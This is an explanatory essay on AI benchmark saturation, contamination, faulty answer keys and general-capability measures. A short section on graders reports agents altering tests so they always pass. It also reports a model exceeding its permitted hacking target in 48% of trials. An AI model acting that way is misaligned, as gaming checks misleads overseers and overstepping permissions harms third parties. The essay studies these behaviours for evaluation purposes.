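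With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's outputs and the share of the training examples to which the model gives a probability above 1 ÷ W. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

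The table gives the result for birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero.

| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | No limit (the result is negative) |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With enough data, the lowest possible error rate is close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve about that rate. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

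The theorem holds for any training method and any kind of model, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training data contain no false answers and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors where the data contain mistakes or the questions differ from those in training. Of these assumptions, independence is the one that limits which facts the theorem covers. Birthdays are independent of one another, but most results in physics are not, because a model can derive one from another.

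The theorem extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about models that produce statements without being asked a question. According to *Innovation* (2026), that earlier limit no longer constrains models when the training data are large enough, unless one makes an assumption about how probability is spread over the facts.

One reply is that models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

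Abstaining prevents false statements, but it rarely earns marks. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 50% chance of being right scores half a point on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a stated threshold, and penalising mistakes accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, so the same guess would lose 4 points on average. Abstaining would then score better than guessing, but the question would still be unanswered.

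A better reply is that the model can look things up. The theorem limits what a model can answer from its training data, but a model with a search engine can find a birthday it never saw in training. Search fails only when no source it can reach records the fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess in that case.

Web search made little difference to the physics results. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with search and 46 without it, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They conclude that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas a person would have to look up.

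None of this contradicts the weak reading, because once a benchmark of birthdays exists, developers can add those birthdays to the training data. The theorem applies when a model's training data is fixed before the questions are chosen, as it is for any benchmark that hasn't been written yet.

### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also give the right answer and be marked wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each subject, and from these Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all the questions contain errors. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions contained errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. The answer key for one logic question accepts a formula but rejects the same formula without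 its redundant brackets.

The 6.49% includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, where a good model can still match the key by luck. A model that always answered correctly would therefore score between about 93.5% and 100%, and it would have to reproduce the key's mistakes to get full marks. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones, and suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty ones.

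Filtering out questions that models can answer raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 9,700. The filter leaves only 1,940 sound questions but keeps nearly all of the 300 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 13%, and expert reviewers have to find them among questions that few people can answer.

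Humanity's Last Exam seems to have had this problem. When Phan and colleagues had experts check its answers, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of them, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In some of these cases, the reviewer may have been wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On items where the question or its answer was corrected, models' accuracy rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points. Models had helped with the checking, though, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

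The two versions of the test also show that no model can pass every benchmark. The original answer to one question, about a technique for speeding up language models, was a rate of less than 1, which Zhai and colleagues corrected to exactly 1. No answer can match both keys, so no model can reliably get full marks on both versions. The strong reading therefore has to exclude benchmarks with wrong keys, and identifying them can take a great deal of expert work.

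In theoretical physics, models' answers have begun to expose errors in the reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it failed. When they consulted the specialists who had written those problems, the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every case.

When models were weak, a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key almost always meant that the model was wrong. If a model is right 98% of the time and the key has errors in several of 50 problems, a mismatch more likely means that the key is wrong. But checking only the mismatches would miss any mistake that the model and the specialist had both made. Proof checkers avoid much of this difficulty because they don't need a stored answer.

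### Limits that people share

Most of these limits apply equally to people. Turing modelled computation on a human clerk working with pencil and paper, and his proof covers any fixed procedure that a person could follow. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued, from a closely related theorem of Kurt Gödel, that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine following fixed rules can prove. In the halting example, a mathematician who knows that H never errs can tell that D runs forever, while H cannot. But nobody has shown that people can recognise, for every machine that never errs, that it never errs.

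People can't reliably guess coin flips or strangers' birthdays either. An expert who answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, and a professor would score zero on a test made only of questions they had got wrong. These failures are no evidence that a model's intelligence differs in kind from a person's.

People may be better than models at recognising when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while models are always being tested. They attribute the difference to how the tests are scored, which developers can change.

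People are much further than models from the breadth that the strong reading of "every question" requires. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, but GPT-6 Astra solved 49.

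## How fast benchmarks saturate, and why scores reach the ceiling

Models have often gone from failing a benchmark to getting nearly perfect scores within a few years, and in 2026 sometimes within months. This record is the main evidence for the weak reading of the trainability claim, that for any given benchmark, developers can train a model to pass it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the models got their scores. A model may have learned the skill being tested, but it may also have seen the answers, practised the test's format or found a way to fool the grader.

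### From launch to late 2026

The table gives an early score and a recent one for six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% (blind guessing) | Over 90% (by January 2025) |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 6.9% (March 2021) | 99.2% (2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 38.8% (November 2023) | 96.0% (September 2026) |
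| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to real software | 33.4% (2024) | 94–95% (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | About 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (late 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle environments | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

Models had nearly reached the highest achievable score on MMLU before the other benchmarks in the table became easy. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. Gema and colleagues found errors in MMLU's answer key, so even a perfect model might score only about 93.5%.

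The MATH-500 figures and the early GPQA Diamond score come from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks. The September 2026 scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The SWE-bench Verified figures are less certain. CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker* dates the 33.4% score to March 2024, five months before the benchmark came out, so someone must have tested that model later. The tracker gives 93.9% as the best score in June 2026, while TokenFeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* gives 95%.

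Models have improved on Humanity's Last Exam more slowly than its organisers thought they might. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers considered it plausible at launch that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score was still 48.4% on February 12, 2026. The leading model had scored 21% in June 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although that model refused 9% of the tasks or handed them over to another model.

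Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the 74.2% in the table for a model with tools. Tools matter a good deal on this test. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% with tools. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor scored 7.8%, according to The Next Web (2026). Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI ran the model with its own software and changed two settings, which it says do not specifically target this benchmark.

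### Replacing the easy questions

When a benchmark saturates, organisations that rank models have to change their tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, released the index's fifth version on October 27, 2026. The company removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three more (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private questions or held-out answers now account for 60% of the index, the first time they have made up the majority. The legacy tests listed in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* include GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, the original Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

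HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, replaced Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall, scoring 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on reasoning and 50% on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs this test without tools, so models can't look up obscure facts they never learned.

Removing easy questions lowers scores even if no model has changed. CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it still solved the other 30, its score on all 70 would be about 84%. The shorter test is better at distinguishing the best models from one another, but a reader who sees 72% may underestimate how much of the original test GPT-6 Astra can solve.

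New tests can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to OpenAI's announcement. On version 5, they scored 49 and 57 respectively, according to a comparison by Google DeepMind. Neither change measures progress over time, and Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to do that.

Scores also depend on how much computation the model uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 at its low effort setting and 58 at its maximum setting, which cost about ten times as much per task. A single percentage therefore doesn't show how much the tester spent to get it.

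### When the tasks are too short

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, ran into a different kind of ceiling. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

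To estimate h accurately, METR needs both tasks that the model usually fails and tasks it usually passes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

A month later the suite was nearly too easy again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March expected it to exceed 100 hours.

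No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR's results also put the model's 80% time horizon at about 70 minutes. A curve through the 50% and 80% horizons still gives a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task. Because the suite lacks longer tasks that the model mostly fails, there is little evidence about the curve beyond 30 hours.

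In this range, better results can even lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says measuring stronger models requires still longer tasks. The shortage of long tasks also affected estimates of how fast models improve. The time horizon had doubled about every 165 days since 2023 when measured with the old suite, and about every 131 days with the new one.

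### An index of saturation

When every leading model scores 99%, a benchmark has clearly reached its ceiling. When the scores are 93% and 91%, the benchmark may or may not still be able to distinguish the models. To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues proposed an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores.

Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the effective number of questions. The calculation has three steps:

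standard error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error

index = exp(−R²)

The standard error measures how much the gap might vary if testers drew another set of similar questions. When the gap is much smaller than the standard error, R is close to zero and the index is close to 1. The index falls toward zero as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

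Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the best model scores 93% while the fifth-best scores 91%, a difference of ten questions. For n, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of 500, about 22.4, instead of 500 itself, which changes the answer. They chose the square root because their tests range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they did not want the largest tests to dominate.

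| Effective number of questions | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 (the square root of 500) | 8.1 points | 0.25 | 0.94 | Very high |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 1.17 | 0.26 | Low |

Because the effective number of questions is only the square root of the actual number, a test must be very large to separate two close scores. Distinguishing 93% from 91% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about two million questions, compared with about 1,400 if every question counted.

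The "low" label in the second row is also misleading. At R = 1.17, the gap is not statistically significant, which would require R above 1.96, or an index below about 0.02. A benchmark can therefore be labeled as having low saturation even when the study's own test finds no significant difference between its leading models. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Comparing the models question by question would usually be more precise.

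With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. If all questions counted, only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) would stay in the same category. The ranking changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two methods. The index is therefore safer for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for claiming that nearly half are saturated.

### Close together, but not always near 100%

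By this index, models can also saturate a benchmark without getting most of its questions right. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling. But they use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model's score is automatically near it.

LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, had a saturation index of 0.99 when the best scores were around 79%. Five models scoring 20% could produce a similar index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and call it stagnation when models cluster well below a benchmark's real ceiling. A later model could still score higher than the rest.

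Humanity's Last Exam shows the opposite. Its index was 0.22 in the study. Five of the best scores with tools in later announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic range from 63.6% to 74.2%, which gives an index of about 0.26. The index has barely changed, although these scores are much higher than the 38.3% that led the public leaderboard early in 2026. Tracking that progress requires a separate measure of distance from 100%.

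### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were associated with saturation. They drew most of the sample from tests that major developers used repeatedly in their reports, so it is weighted towards popular benchmarks.

Age had a weak effect in the raw data. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a statistical model that included several properties at once, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The model explained about 88% of the variation, but a close fit is easier to get with many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

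Models have become better at many things, and older tests contain questions that people thought were hard for weaker models, so an effect of age on saturation would not by itself show that developers had trained on old tests. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the same kind of test narrows the differences between models, but say that their analysis cannot identify the cause.

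Tests with more questions had lower saturation. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error and so raise R for the same gap. A large test is still useful for detecting differences that a small one couldn't distinguish from noise, but the result doesn't mean that a large test is harder to master.

Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the study included only four private tests, against 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, chance alone could have produced that result about 6% of the time, so the study had little power to detect a benefit from keeping tests private. Artificial Analysis's move towards private questions is still reasonable, particularly since public answers are easier to copy.

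Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that had stayed useful for a long time. But by September 2026, five models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version, according to OpenAI. Expert design seems to have delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

The evidence for other apparent protections against saturation was weaker. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only tests, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did avoiding a fixed template for the questions.

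### Telling the explanations apart

A high score is compatible with several explanations, but they make different predictions about what happens when testers change the test.

| Reason for the high score | New questions, same format | Same questions, new format | Better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| Contamination | Falls | Often stays high | Stays high |
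| Practice with the format | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Exploited grader | Often stays high | Depends on the grader | Falls |

These explanations can combine. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and can solve 60% of the other questions. It will score 25% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. The score overstates its ability by ten points, but most of its correct answers come from solving the questions.

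### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after having experts review 1,699 problems. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. It cannot see the grading tests, which check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works.

That review missed many faulty tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

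About 49 problems had tests that were too narrow. One asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. A programmer could make the change correctly with a differently named function and still fail. About 26 problems had tests that were too wide. One of them described a single fault, but its tests checked the fixes for three. The remaining seven had other faults.

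One would expect the faulty tests to hold scores down. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, so scores seemed to be approaching that limit.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to anyone who hasn't seen it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One test required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

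OpenAI then tested whether three models from different companies had memorized parts of the benchmark. For each problem, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the original fix, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a problem's description and its fix when given only the problem's identification number.

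These results demonstrate contamination, but they do not measure how many points it added, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI reported evidence that exposure made success more likely, and stopped publishing scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its search found less contamination and no case of a model reproducing a complete fix from memory.

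A later model that scores 95% passes 475 problems. Only 418 lie outside the group of 82 with known faults, so the model must pass at least 57 of the faulty ones. At 93.9%, it must pass at least about 51. The audit did not prove that every faulty problem was impossible, so some passes may come from good guesses about how the project's programmers usually write code. Even so, the last ten points on this benchmark are poor evidence of better programming.

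### Older questions and newer ones

Researchers can estimate the effect of contamination by writing new questions and seeing whether scores fall. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

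Memorisation could explain much of the fall, but the newer vulnerabilities might also be harder. Testers would need to compare old and new tasks of equal difficulty to separate the two effects. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor by 21.5 points on the old vulnerabilities and by 33.5 points on the new ones, which is evidence that its advantage did not come entirely from memorising the original benchmark.

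METR recalculated models' 50% time horizons without the public tasks in its suite. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, which is some evidence against widespread contamination of the suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That drop did not establish contamination either. Most of it came from five public tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning system. The model is especially good at this kind of optimisation, simple checks found no sign that it had memorised those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks. With so few long tasks in the suite, leaving out five can change the result a great deal even without contamination.

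### Practice with the test's format

A model can get better at taking a test without seeing any of its questions. It may learn to put the answer where a grading script can find it, to spend the right amount of time, or to recognise the kind of solution that test writers prefer. Similarly, a student who works through old mathematics exams learns some mathematics and also how to pass that exam.

Yang's experiment, described earlier, gives one measure of this effect in models. With a short limit on answer length, 82% of the improvement after training came from answering within the limit. That helps users who need short answers, but a reader who took the higher score as evidence of better mathematical reasoning would usually be wrong.

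The effect persists if new questions keep the same format. This may be one reason LiveCodeBench, which also changes its questions over time, had a high saturation index (0.77) in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. General improvement in programming could also explain this result.

Researchers can test whether a newer model outscores an older one because it has learned the test format by giving both models the same practice with that format before testing them. If the gap in scores disappears, the newer model had mainly learned how to take the test, while any gap that remains has another cause. Changing the question format takes less work, but it may also make the questions harder.

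This kind of practice is compatible with the trainability claim, but it matters more for the economic claim, because employers rarely present tasks in a benchmark's format and may not tell the model how to mark its final answer.

### Passing without doing the task

Graders can also accept work they should reject. An agent that can change the tests for its program may make them always pass instead of fixing the fault. A better grader uses tests the agent can't change. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get a high score without doing the intended work.

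Some published scores now include a correction for this. Google DeepMind labels its results on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of agents that work through a command line, "Cheating-adjusted". On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business software tasks, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule.

OpenAI measured a behaviour closely related to cheating on benchmarks. It gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test did not measure how often either model cheats on ordinary benchmarks, but it shows that a model's behaviour when it cannot succeed honestly can change greatly from one version to the next, so two models with equal scores may have earned them differently.

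Recent coding scores are much lower under stricter grading. FrontierCode 2.0 uses 132 private tasks to test whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the best model scored 46%, far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks may also account for some of the difference.

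### Evidence of real mastery

The best evidence that models have learned the skill comes from tests that are hard to pass without it. The unpublished physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved are one example. The machine-checked proofs of open problems are stronger evidence, because no answer existed for the models to copy.

New cybersecurity tests support the same conclusion on a smaller scale. In SRE-Bench, models must work out how a program functions from its compiled form, without its source code. OpenAI chose it partly to avoid relying on historical vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given four attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2%.

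Models are also improving on private tests that they have not saturated. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Because the tasks are private, memorisation probably doesn't explain the gain, though practice with similar tasks may have contributed. Each version still failed more than half of the tasks, so the benchmark can still measure progress that SWE-bench Verified no longer can.

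## What success on many benchmarks says about general ability

Companies usually publish a new model's scores on many benchmarks when they launch it. Google's table for Gemini 3, for example, showed the best score of any model on nineteen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A reader of such a table usually wants to know how well the model will do tasks that aren't in it. For that purpose, the tests are a sample that should represent the tasks the reader cares about.

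### Why a larger sample can still mislead

Suppose a teacher tests a pupil on 100 words picked at random from a list of 5,000 French words, and the pupil knows 90. The pupil probably knows between about 4,200 and 4,800 words on the list, although the test covered only 2% of the list.

That conclusion depends on how the teacher chose the words. If the pupil had seen the list beforehand, a problem called contamination, the score would be weak evidence of how many of the other 4,900 words they know. Even a new, secret list will overstate the pupil's vocabulary if it contains only words about food and travel and the pupil has studied mainly those.

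Benchmark designers are in a similar position, because they mostly choose tasks they can score. Suppose checkable tasks make up 90% of the tests but only 40% of the work an employer wants done, and that a model succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 50% of the others.

average on the tests = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

success at work = 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

With 100 test tasks, chance could move the average by about seven points either way, so a tester would report a range of 79% to 93%. With 10,000 tasks, the range shrinks to between 85.3% and 86.7%. The extra tasks make the tester more confident in the average, but it is still 20 points too high for this employer.

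The error is the difference in the mix of tasks multiplied by the difference in ability, or (0.9 − 0.4) × (90% − 50%). An employer who knew both success rates could correct the error by weighting the checkable tasks at 40%. But estimating the 50% rate requires many hard-to-score tasks, and testers have few of them.

If the model were equally good at both kinds of task, the error would be zero whatever the mix. If it were better at one kind, a biased sample could still be useful as long as success on the two kinds always rose together, because a reader could learn the relationship from older models and apply it to new ones. How much we can infer about general ability from benchmarks therefore depends on how closely different abilities are correlated across models.

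### Combining benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

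C is the model's ability, called its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.368, so the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59%. The original ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is near 145.4, while WeirdML can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

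Epoch AI uses a program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but when two models have no benchmark in common, the formula can link them through other models that share benchmarks with both.

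A single number for each model fits benchmark scores well, although Ho and colleagues say it cannot capture everything a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores. *Messier* (2026) applied a similar formula to a separate collection of agent trials and ranked models in broadly the same order as Epoch AI.

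But splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any information. Gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

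Combining many tests also does not reduce the bias in the earlier example. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and fall far short of covering all economically useful tasks.

### How much one factor explains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for an underlying quantity that would explain this. Researchers look for a general factor in AI models by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation in scores between models, and reporting what share of the variation it captures.

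That share needs a baseline. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and one factor still captures 20%. With an r of 0.71, it captures 77%.

Published estimates vary widely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a new estimate and an earlier one by Ilić and Gignac. The table lists both, along with figures from Epoch AI, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

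| Analysis | Data | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) | 77 open models | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

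For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60% for tests of people.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread. Krakauer's five benchmarks all have short questions with definite answers, while Epoch AI's set also includes computer use, vision and long agent tasks. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models. The methods differ too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, which Krakauer and Epoch AI used, treats all variation, including measurement error, as shared between tests. Factor analysis sets aside the part of the variation specific to each test.

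Researchers disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one. But in every analysis in the table, one factor accounts for a large share of the variation.

Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, so models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark tended to be good for their date on the others.

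Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% to 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than evidence of hidden specialisation. The factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic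 with writing short programs, are more informative.

### One ability or many improved together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

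For example, suppose ten companies each split their training budget evenly between mathematics and programming, and practice in one subject does nothing for the other. The companies with larger budgets produce models that are better at both, so scores in the two subjects are almost perfectly correlated. Then one company moves its whole mathematics budget to programming. Its next model improves at programming but not at mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the correlation.

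Training scale is one such shared cause. *Observational Scaling Laws* found that within each family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. More computation could produce this result by strengthening either one general ability or many separate ones.

The difference appears when developers concentrate on particular tasks. Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a second factor on which models scored higher if they were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken.

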